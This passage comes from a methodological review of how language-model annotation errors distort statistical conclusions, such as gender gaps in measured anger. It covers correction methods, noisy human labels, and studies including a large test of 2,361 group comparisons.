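| Headline wording and stance on warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

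A negative gain means that adding the model's labels made the estimate worse than using human labels alone. But the version with random selection also lacked power tuning, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing texts well. For the share of right-leaning news, the choice made almost no difference.

In the headline study, GPT-4o's labels alone gave an odds ratio above 1 when the true one was below 1. A researcher would have concluded that headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern, when they were actually less likely to. This happened even though GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more closely on this task than on the other two.

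In a study of gender, a model might be confidently wrong about women's anger in particular. Humans would then check too few of the posts it misjudged, making the confidence interval wider than necessary. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the researcher knows each post's chance of selection.

### Modelling the errors in a regression

Another approach is to model the classifier's errors statistically and estimate that model together with the regression. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, developed such a method after finding that a highly accurate classifier could produce misleading results. They analysed 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, matched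 the human toxicity labels 92 percent of the time, but it was more likely to label a harmless comment toxic if the writer disclosed such an identity.

The researchers then ran two regressions, each once with the human labels and once with Perspective's. When toxicity was the outcome, likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but not with the human labels. When toxicity was an explanatory variable and identity disclosure was the outcome, using Perspective's labels made a direct relationship between likes and disclosure disappear. Correcting the regressions with 10,000 randomly chosen human labels fixed both errors.

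Their method, maximum likelihood adjustment, uses the gold label where there is one. For every other text, it considers both possible true labels and weights each by its probability. In a study of anger and gender, the probability that the classifier labels a woman's post angry is

P(angry | woman) × TPR for women + P(calm | woman) × FPR for women

and the formula for men has the same form. The method finds the rates of anger and the error rates that best fit all the data at once. The researcher has to let the error rates depend on gender, and on anything else in the regression that affects them. Leaving gender out would repeat the mistake of pooling the error rates.

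TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested this method and three others on simulated data, with 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were only 72 to 74 percent accurate.

| What the classifier measures | Its errors | Methods that recovered the true coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variable | Unrelated to the outcome | Maximum likelihood adjustment, multiple imputation, calibration |
| Explanatory variable | Related to the outcome | Maximum likelihood adjustment, multiple imputation |
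| Outcome | Unrelated to the explanatory variables | Maximum likelihood adjustment |
| Outcome | Related to an explanatory variable | Maximum likelihood adjustment |

Multiple imputation fills in the missing gold labels many times with plausible values and averages the results. Calibration predicts the true value of an explanatory variable from the classifier's label and the other explanatory variables, but it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. The fourth method used only summary error rates, which can't reflect differences between groups, and it failed in every scenario.

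The last row of the table describes a study of whether women's posts are angrier than men's. Even in that case, maximum likelihood adjustment was much more precise than human labels alone only when the corpus was large, and its confidence intervals became unreliable when there were few human labels. Estimates from human labels alone were right on average in all four scenarios. When a classifier measured an explanatory variable and its errors depended on the outcome, the uncorrected coefficient had the wrong sign.

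The simulations did not include design-based supervised learning or prediction-powered inference. For estimating a gender gap in an outcome, they seem safer than maximum likelihood adjustment, because they rely on how the researcher drew the sample and not on a correct model of the classifier's errors. Maximum likelihood adjustment, however, also works when the classifier measures an explanatory variable, a case the 2023 version of design-based supervised learning does not cover.

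Researchers had rarely used these methods. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published from 2013 to 2021 that used text classifiers, and only one corrected for the classifier's errors.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Every correction that relies on gold labels moves the estimate towards the result those labels would give, including any error from the coders' mistakes. Suppose 20 percent of posts by each gender are angry, but human coders recognise 90 percent of women's angry posts and only 80 percent of men's. Even a perfect correction of the model's labels would give estimates of 18 percent for women and 16 percent for men. More gold labels from the same coders would only narrow the confidence interval around this false gap of 2 percentage points.

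Taking a majority vote doesn't remove errors that coders share. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulates two coders who label a tenth of 50,000 texts and tend to mislabel the same difficult ones. When their majority label was used as the gold standard, the corrected regression coefficient was at least 0.41 below its true value of 1, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value.

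Chew and Williams propose a two-step correction. An expert reviews a random part of the coders' sample. Researchers use the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the model's. With this method, 94 to 96 percent of the intervals contained the true value. The typical error was 10 to 17 percent smaller than when the researchers used only the expert's labels, except in the hardest scenario, where the coders' labels added almost nothing.

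The expert can concentrate on texts where the coders disagree but must also review some where they agree, to catch mistakes they share. If both coders overlook men's sadness, they will agree on many of the posts they get wrong. The expert's own bias remains. If experts also miss more of men's sadness than women's, only labels from the people who wrote the posts could correct the estimate.

### Non-random samples and rare categories

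The proof for design-based supervised learning requires every text to have a known chance of selection above zero. The chances can differ between texts if the researcher records them. The method fails when the researcher doesn't know how the sample was drawn, as with posts that an earlier project happened to label.

Dropping difficult posts after drawing the sample has the same effect. In the anger example, the 500 gold-labelled posts by men should contain 40 false positives and 15 misses. If the coders find 20 of the false positives too ambiguous and the researcher discards them, the model's average error appears to be 1 percentage point, not 5. The corrected rate for men is then 24 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. A validation sample like the one in the Truth Social study, which left out posts that the coders disagreed on, is therefore unsuitable for correcting estimates.

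Samples of hard cases are misleading in the opposite direction. Crayton found that the automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.67 on a sample with many difficult responses and 0.92 on a balanced one. The difficult sample was useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes the scorer made, but using the error rates from that sample to correct the whole study would have corrected for more errors than the scorer made.

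Rates of rare categories are hard to correct even with a perfectly random sample. Suppose only 1 percent of men's posts are angry and the classifier has the same error rates as before. It will label 10.75 percent of the posts angry, barely more than its FPR of 10 percent. With 500 gold labels, the estimated FPR will exceed the measured rate nearly 30 percent of the time, and the classical correction will then give a negative rate of anger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such negative results with zero, which is a possible rate but tells the researcher little about the true one.

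If the model never applies the label, its output provides no information for a statistical correction to use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations for defects and flagged none in one batch. Prediction-powered inference would still give a valid estimate, but it would rely entirely on the human labels, and 500 random posts would contain only about five angry ones.

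Gold-labeling more of the posts that the model labels angry helps to measure false positives, but it gives each angry post that the model missed more influence on the estimate. If the researcher gold-labels only 1 percent of the posts that the model called calm, each angry post found among them counts as 100. In a corpus of 10,000 posts, finding one raises the estimated rate of anger by one percentage point. For a very rare category, it may be better to study the texts that the model finds than to estimate the gap between women and men.

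### When gender is uncertain too

All the corrections to measured anger so far assume that the researcher knows each writer's gender. In the earlier forum example, wrong guesses about gender shrank every gap to about two thirds of its true size, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6.7 even if every anger label were correct.

The solution is to obtain both the true gender and the gold anger label for each text in the random sample. The researcher can then correct the number of angry posts by women and the total number of posts by women in the same way as before, and divide the first by the second. For a regression, maximum likelihood adjustment can treat gender as the misclassified explanatory variable. It works better than calibration here because a model that predicts "man" more often for angry posts makes errors that are related to the outcome.

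Some newer methods need no gold labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* combines at least three imperfect labels for each text and works for explanatory variables with two categories, which is how most studies treat gender. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) also uses repeated measurements, and notes that researchers who can observe the errors directly don't have to assume that errors are independent across measurements. Independence is doubtful for gender, because language models that all associate speeches about economics with men will tend to mislabel the same women.

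Researchers can usually learn an author's true gender only by asking, and the authors who answer are not a random sample. If women who post angrily are less willing to reply, for example, the researcher no longer knows each text's chance of having a gold label, and the correction is no longer guaranteed to remove the bias.

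## How often does annotation error change a study's conclusion?

How often uncorrected labels lead to a wrong conclusion matters because correcting a biased measurement can take thousands of hand labels. In one very large test, labels from even the best language models led to a wrong conclusion in almost a third of comparisons between two groups of texts. Two other studies found that biases related to social groups had little effect on models' labels. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. The large test gives no separate figure for comparisons of women and men.

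### A test of 2,361 comparisons

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 data sets. The tasks included labelling emotion in Reddit comments, hate speech in tweets and the political slant of news articles. Eighteen models, from open ones with 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels using at least five prompts per task.

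The researchers then divided each data set into two groups in many ways, for example by political party or by whether a text contained a certain word. This gave 2,361 comparisons. For each, they used regression to test whether a label was significantly more common in one group, first with the human labels and then with each model's. A model's labels could hide or reverse a significant difference found with the human labels, or show a false one where the human labels showed none.

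| Source of labels | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The combined rate gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31 percent. If only a tenth of the comparisons involved a real difference, GPT-4o's labels would lead to the wrong conclusion slightly less often, about 27 percent of the time.

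Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but GPT-4o found false ones as often as the smallest Llama model did. The small model probably didn't find more because its labels are so noisy, and noise rarely produces a significant difference of any kind. Random labels produced even fewer false differences, but they also missed nearly all the real ones.

When a model did detect a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by an average of 41 to 77 percent, depending on the model. Only 2.7 percent of the differences that GPT-4o correctly detected were within 10 percent of the size found with human labels.

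The rate of wrong conclusions also varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion in 7 percent of comparisons when the task was to decide whether a bill in the US Congress was about the economy. The rate was 31 percent for labeling emotion in Reddit comments and 49 percent for labeling the slant of news articles.

A high F1 score gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. One task used essays from 1969 in which 11-year-olds imagined their lives at 25, and the label recorded whether the child mentioned being a housewife. Baumann and colleagues found cases in this task where the F1 score was 0.93 but half of the conclusions were wrong.

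Of the 93 papers that Baumann and colleagues reviewed, only four mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in a later statistical analysis. Eighty-five recommended using language models for annotation, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those did not discuss validating the model. The other eight, including the study of the Rohingya interviews, advised against using language models for annotation.

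### Do prompts matter?

Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict which comparisons would go wrong. Their regression explained about 15 percent of the variation. More than half of that came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, and another fifth came from the task. The F1 score contributed 8 percent, and prompt choices contributed about 0.1 percent.

Prompts can still matter. The regression compared only prompts with and without worked examples, and short prompts with detailed ones. It also held the F1 score constant, so it left out any benefit from prompts that raise that score. For a typical model, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 percentage points in F1.

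The effect of prompts is easier to see when a researcher can choose among them. In 94 percent of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 98 percent of the comparisons with a real difference, at least one combination hid it, and in 68 percent at least one reversed it. With only the seven best models, the figures fell to 70 percent for false differences, 68 percent for hidden ones and 20 percent for reversed ones.

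Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

The researchers found no significant relationship between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence, because they had dropped many texts on which annotators disagreed. Of the tasks with a known level of agreement, only five had less than perfect agreement.

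### Significance thresholds and older models

The test counts a conclusion as wrong whenever replacing human labels with a model's moves a result across the usual significance threshold. If a comparison has a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's, the test counts a missed difference, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates were highest near the threshold, where the chance of a false difference was nearly 70 percent.

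Baumann and colleagues tested whether the model's estimate differed significantly from the human one. For GPT-4o, the two differed significantly in 61 percent of the wrong conclusions. Some of the other 39 percent could reflect small shifts around the significance threshold, although the test can also miss real distortions. The estimates also differed significantly in 28 percent of the conclusions that GPT-4o got right, so counting only wrong conclusions leaves out some of the distortion.

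The human labels are an imperfect standard too. They come from a limited number of texts, so some of the differences counted as real may have arisen by chance. When the researchers allowed for this, the combined error rate stayed about the same, with more false differences and fewer missed ones. The calculation still assumed that the human labels were correct.

The best model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer errors. But the results suggest that better models alone won't solve the problem. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the combined error rate of the Llama models by 14 percentage points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by only 5. The rate of false differences, which matters most to someone worried about finding a gender gap that doesn't exist, barely changed with size.

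Results with later models are mixed. Hudde and Taflinger's study of dating across party lines reached nearly the same results with human and model labels. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had eight models relabel Russian television news for a study of how state media report on the economy. The human labels showed that broadcasters linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Labels from some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, led to the same result, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B led to the opposite one.

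### Are a few human labels better than a model?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. The methods differed in how researchers chose the texts for people to label, how they chose the model, and whether they used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or used them to correct the model's labels.

The rate of false differences was about 10 percent with just 100 human labels and no model, and 30 percent or more when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. Confidence-driven inference, one of the statistical corrections, brought the rate down to the intended 5 percent with the same 100 labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it substantially. But the corrections missed real differences far more often than the uncorrected mix did, in some cases by 60 percentage points.

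A low rate of false differences is weak evidence of accurate annotation on its own, since random labels also produced a low rate. A sample of 100 posts is too small to detect most gender gaps. With 50 posts by each gender, about 20 percent of them angry, the margin of error on the gap is about 16 percentage points, so a study would usually miss a true gap of 10 points.

A sample of 1,000 human labels is more useful. Used without a model, it gave a combined error rate of about 20 percent, lower on average than any method that used a model's labels. But the test may have favoured human labels. The data sets contained at most about 10,000 texts, and Baumann and colleagues allowed the human sample to cover up to 70 percent of a data set. A sample that large will naturally agree with the full set of human labels, which served as the correct answer. In a corpus of a million posts, 1,000 labels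 would cover 0.1 percent.

The corrections also seem to have performed poorly partly because the samples were small. With small samples, Baumann and colleagues sometimes had to change the settings of both corrections to get any estimate.

When the researchers picked the model that did best on the human-labelled texts, instead of always using GPT-4o, the combined error rate fell by only about 4 percentage points.

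### What the test says about gender

Some of the 2,361 comparisons were between male and female authors, but neither the paper nor its appendices report separate results for these. Their error rate could be higher or lower than the overall rate of 31 percent.

About half of the comparisons grouped texts by information that came with the data, such as the author's gender or party. The rest grouped them by keyword, by length or at random. If the groups are random, a model's errors are unrelated to them, so false differences should be rare. With keyword groups, the word that defines them is part of the text the model reads. A model that associates "Trump" with anger, for example, will make more errors in the texts that mention him. Author gender probably falls between these cases, since a model can detect it only indirectly, from topic and style.

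The researchers inferred gender from first names for one set of politicians' tweets. Wrong guesses would affect both the comparisons that used human labels and those that used model labels, so they probably had little effect on the error rates.

The Rohingya study offers more direct evidence about gender, although on a much smaller scale. ChatGPT's errors varied with the interviewee's sex on several codes. Not all of these codes would lead to a wrong conclusion, because a large real difference between men and women may still be detectable when the difference in error is small.

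### Biased training data with little effect

In *On Measurement Validity and Language Models*, Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2024) examined the narrower problem that a classifier trained mostly on one group's texts may learn how that group writes instead of the concept the researcher wants to measure. For instance, a classifier trained only on men's angry posts might learn to detect swearing and miss other forms of anger.

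The researchers tested three types of classifier on four data sets, using nine ways of dividing people or texts into groups. All three types learned biases from the training data, but the researchers called the effects on the validity of the labels "surprisingly small".

Classifiers that received instructions as well as training examples were more robust to biased training data. One of them, BERT-NLI, reads each text together with a plain-language statement, such as "The author is angry", and judges whether the text supports it. Training it on biased data lowered its average F1 score by only 0.4 percent. Its chance of error on groups missing from the training data rose by only 0.8 percent.

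The instructions may help because they tell the model what to look for, so it depends less on the examples. In *Language Models as Measurement Tools*, Laurer (2024) reports that BERT-NLI performs as well as older algorithms across eight tasks with only about a tenth of the training data.

If the 0.8 percent is a rise in percentage points, biased training data would add at most 0.8 points to a false gap between two groups, much less than the 7-point false gap in the earlier anger example. But both figures are averages, so the effect for gender could be larger or smaller. The abstract that reports them doesn't list the nine group types, so it is unclear whether gender was one of them.

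The experiment also measured only the harm from biased training examples, which are just one source of gender bias. The small effects that Laurer and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the larger ones in the TalkLife study. They also fit Thelwall's finding that the gender balance of the training data made little difference for hotel reviews.

### Whose views do the labels reflect?

People disagree about the right label for concepts such as offensiveness, and a model's labels might match those of some groups more than others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four English-language data sets. Two contained online comments labelled for toxicity, one had comments rated for offensiveness, and one had emails rated for politeness. All four recorded each annotator's gender and education,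 and three also recorded race.

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled the texts using three prompts. The researchers then tested whether a model was more likely to agree with annotators from some groups than from others.

| Data set | Annotators the models agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, social media | People other than men |
| Offensiveness, Reddit | People other than men, but only for GPT-4o mini |
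| Politeness, emails | People other than men, though not always significantly |
| Toxicity, Wikipedia | Men |

The direction of the gender difference varied between data sets, but the models mostly agreed within each one. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences come from the task or the human annotators rather than from a general bias in the models.

The differences were also small. On a scale where 0.5 means a model agrees equally with both groups, the results for gender, race and education ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. If these figures are converted regression coefficients, as seems likely, 0.55 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.22. A model that matched 70 percent of one group's labels would then match 74 percent of the other's. Disagreement among the annotators mattered far more than their demographics, and the choice of model and prompt also mattered.

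Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting the views of particular groups is not a substantial concern when using models for annotation. Their data support this for the groups and tasks they studied, but an average can hide opposite effects. A model might agree more with men on comments about sexual harassment and more with women on other comments, yet show the same overall agreement with each group.

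The study also covers only the gender of the annotators and did not test whether the models made more errors on texts by or about women. A model could agree equally often with female and male annotators and still rate the same remark as ruder when a woman makes it.

### Why the results differ

Laurer et al. and Brown et al. mainly report average performance or agreement, while Baumann et al. tested comparisons between groups. A comparison can be badly wrong even when average performance is good. Yang and Wang show this with a simulation of 10,000 patients, in which annotators read medical notes to see whether a new drug caused more side effects than an older one. The true effect, measured in log-odds, was 1.

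| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 15% of notes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Of the three annotators, the least accurate gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the new drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. A comparison can therefore be wrong even if the average F1 score falls by only 0.4 percent.

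Conversely, a large error does not harm a comparison if it is the same for everyone. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* illustrates this with a regression of students' performance on how specific their goals were. The slope was 0.49 with or without a systematic error in the goal scores. Studies of bias that report only how far a model's labels are from the truth can therefore overstate the danger to a comparison.

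Error rates also depend on the task. GPT-4o's error rate was seven times as high for the slant of news articles as for the topic of bills. A bill usually states its subject, whereas a model has to infer an article's slant from hints, which leaves more room for associations it learned in training. Models often have to infer anger, assertiveness and sexism from hints too, so error rates in studies of gender may be closer to the rate for news slant.

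Annotation error is also less likely to overturn a large real difference than a small one. Yang and Wang had eight models score essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American primary schools. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also gave a significant positive effect, but a smaller one, between 0.19 and 0.35. Using any of these models would have led to the same conclusion that the programme worked, but a school deciding whether it was worth the cost could have been misled.

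The size of the true gap between women's and men's rates of anger determines what kind of mistake a study makes. The classifier from the earlier anger example, which misses more of women's anger and mislabels more of men's calm posts, illustrates this. Suppose 20 percent of men's posts are angry and the study has 4,000 posts by each gender. The gaps in the table are the women's rate minus the men's rate, in percentage points.

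| Women's posts that are angry | True gap | Measured gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | +6.0 | Right direction, far too small |
| 30% | +10 | −0.5 | Real difference missed |
| 25% | +5 | −3.8 | Real difference reversed |
| 20% | 0 | −7.0 | False difference found |
| 10% | −10 | −13.5 | Right direction, too large |

The classifier makes the same errors in every row, but a researcher who tested only the first or last case would conclude that the bias was harmless to the main finding, and one who tested the middle three would conclude that it was harmful.

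Baumann and colleagues used between 150 and about 10,000 texts per task, and missed differences were more common than false ones. Larger corpora would probably raise the share of false differences, since even a small gap caused by annotation error becomes statistically significant with enough texts.
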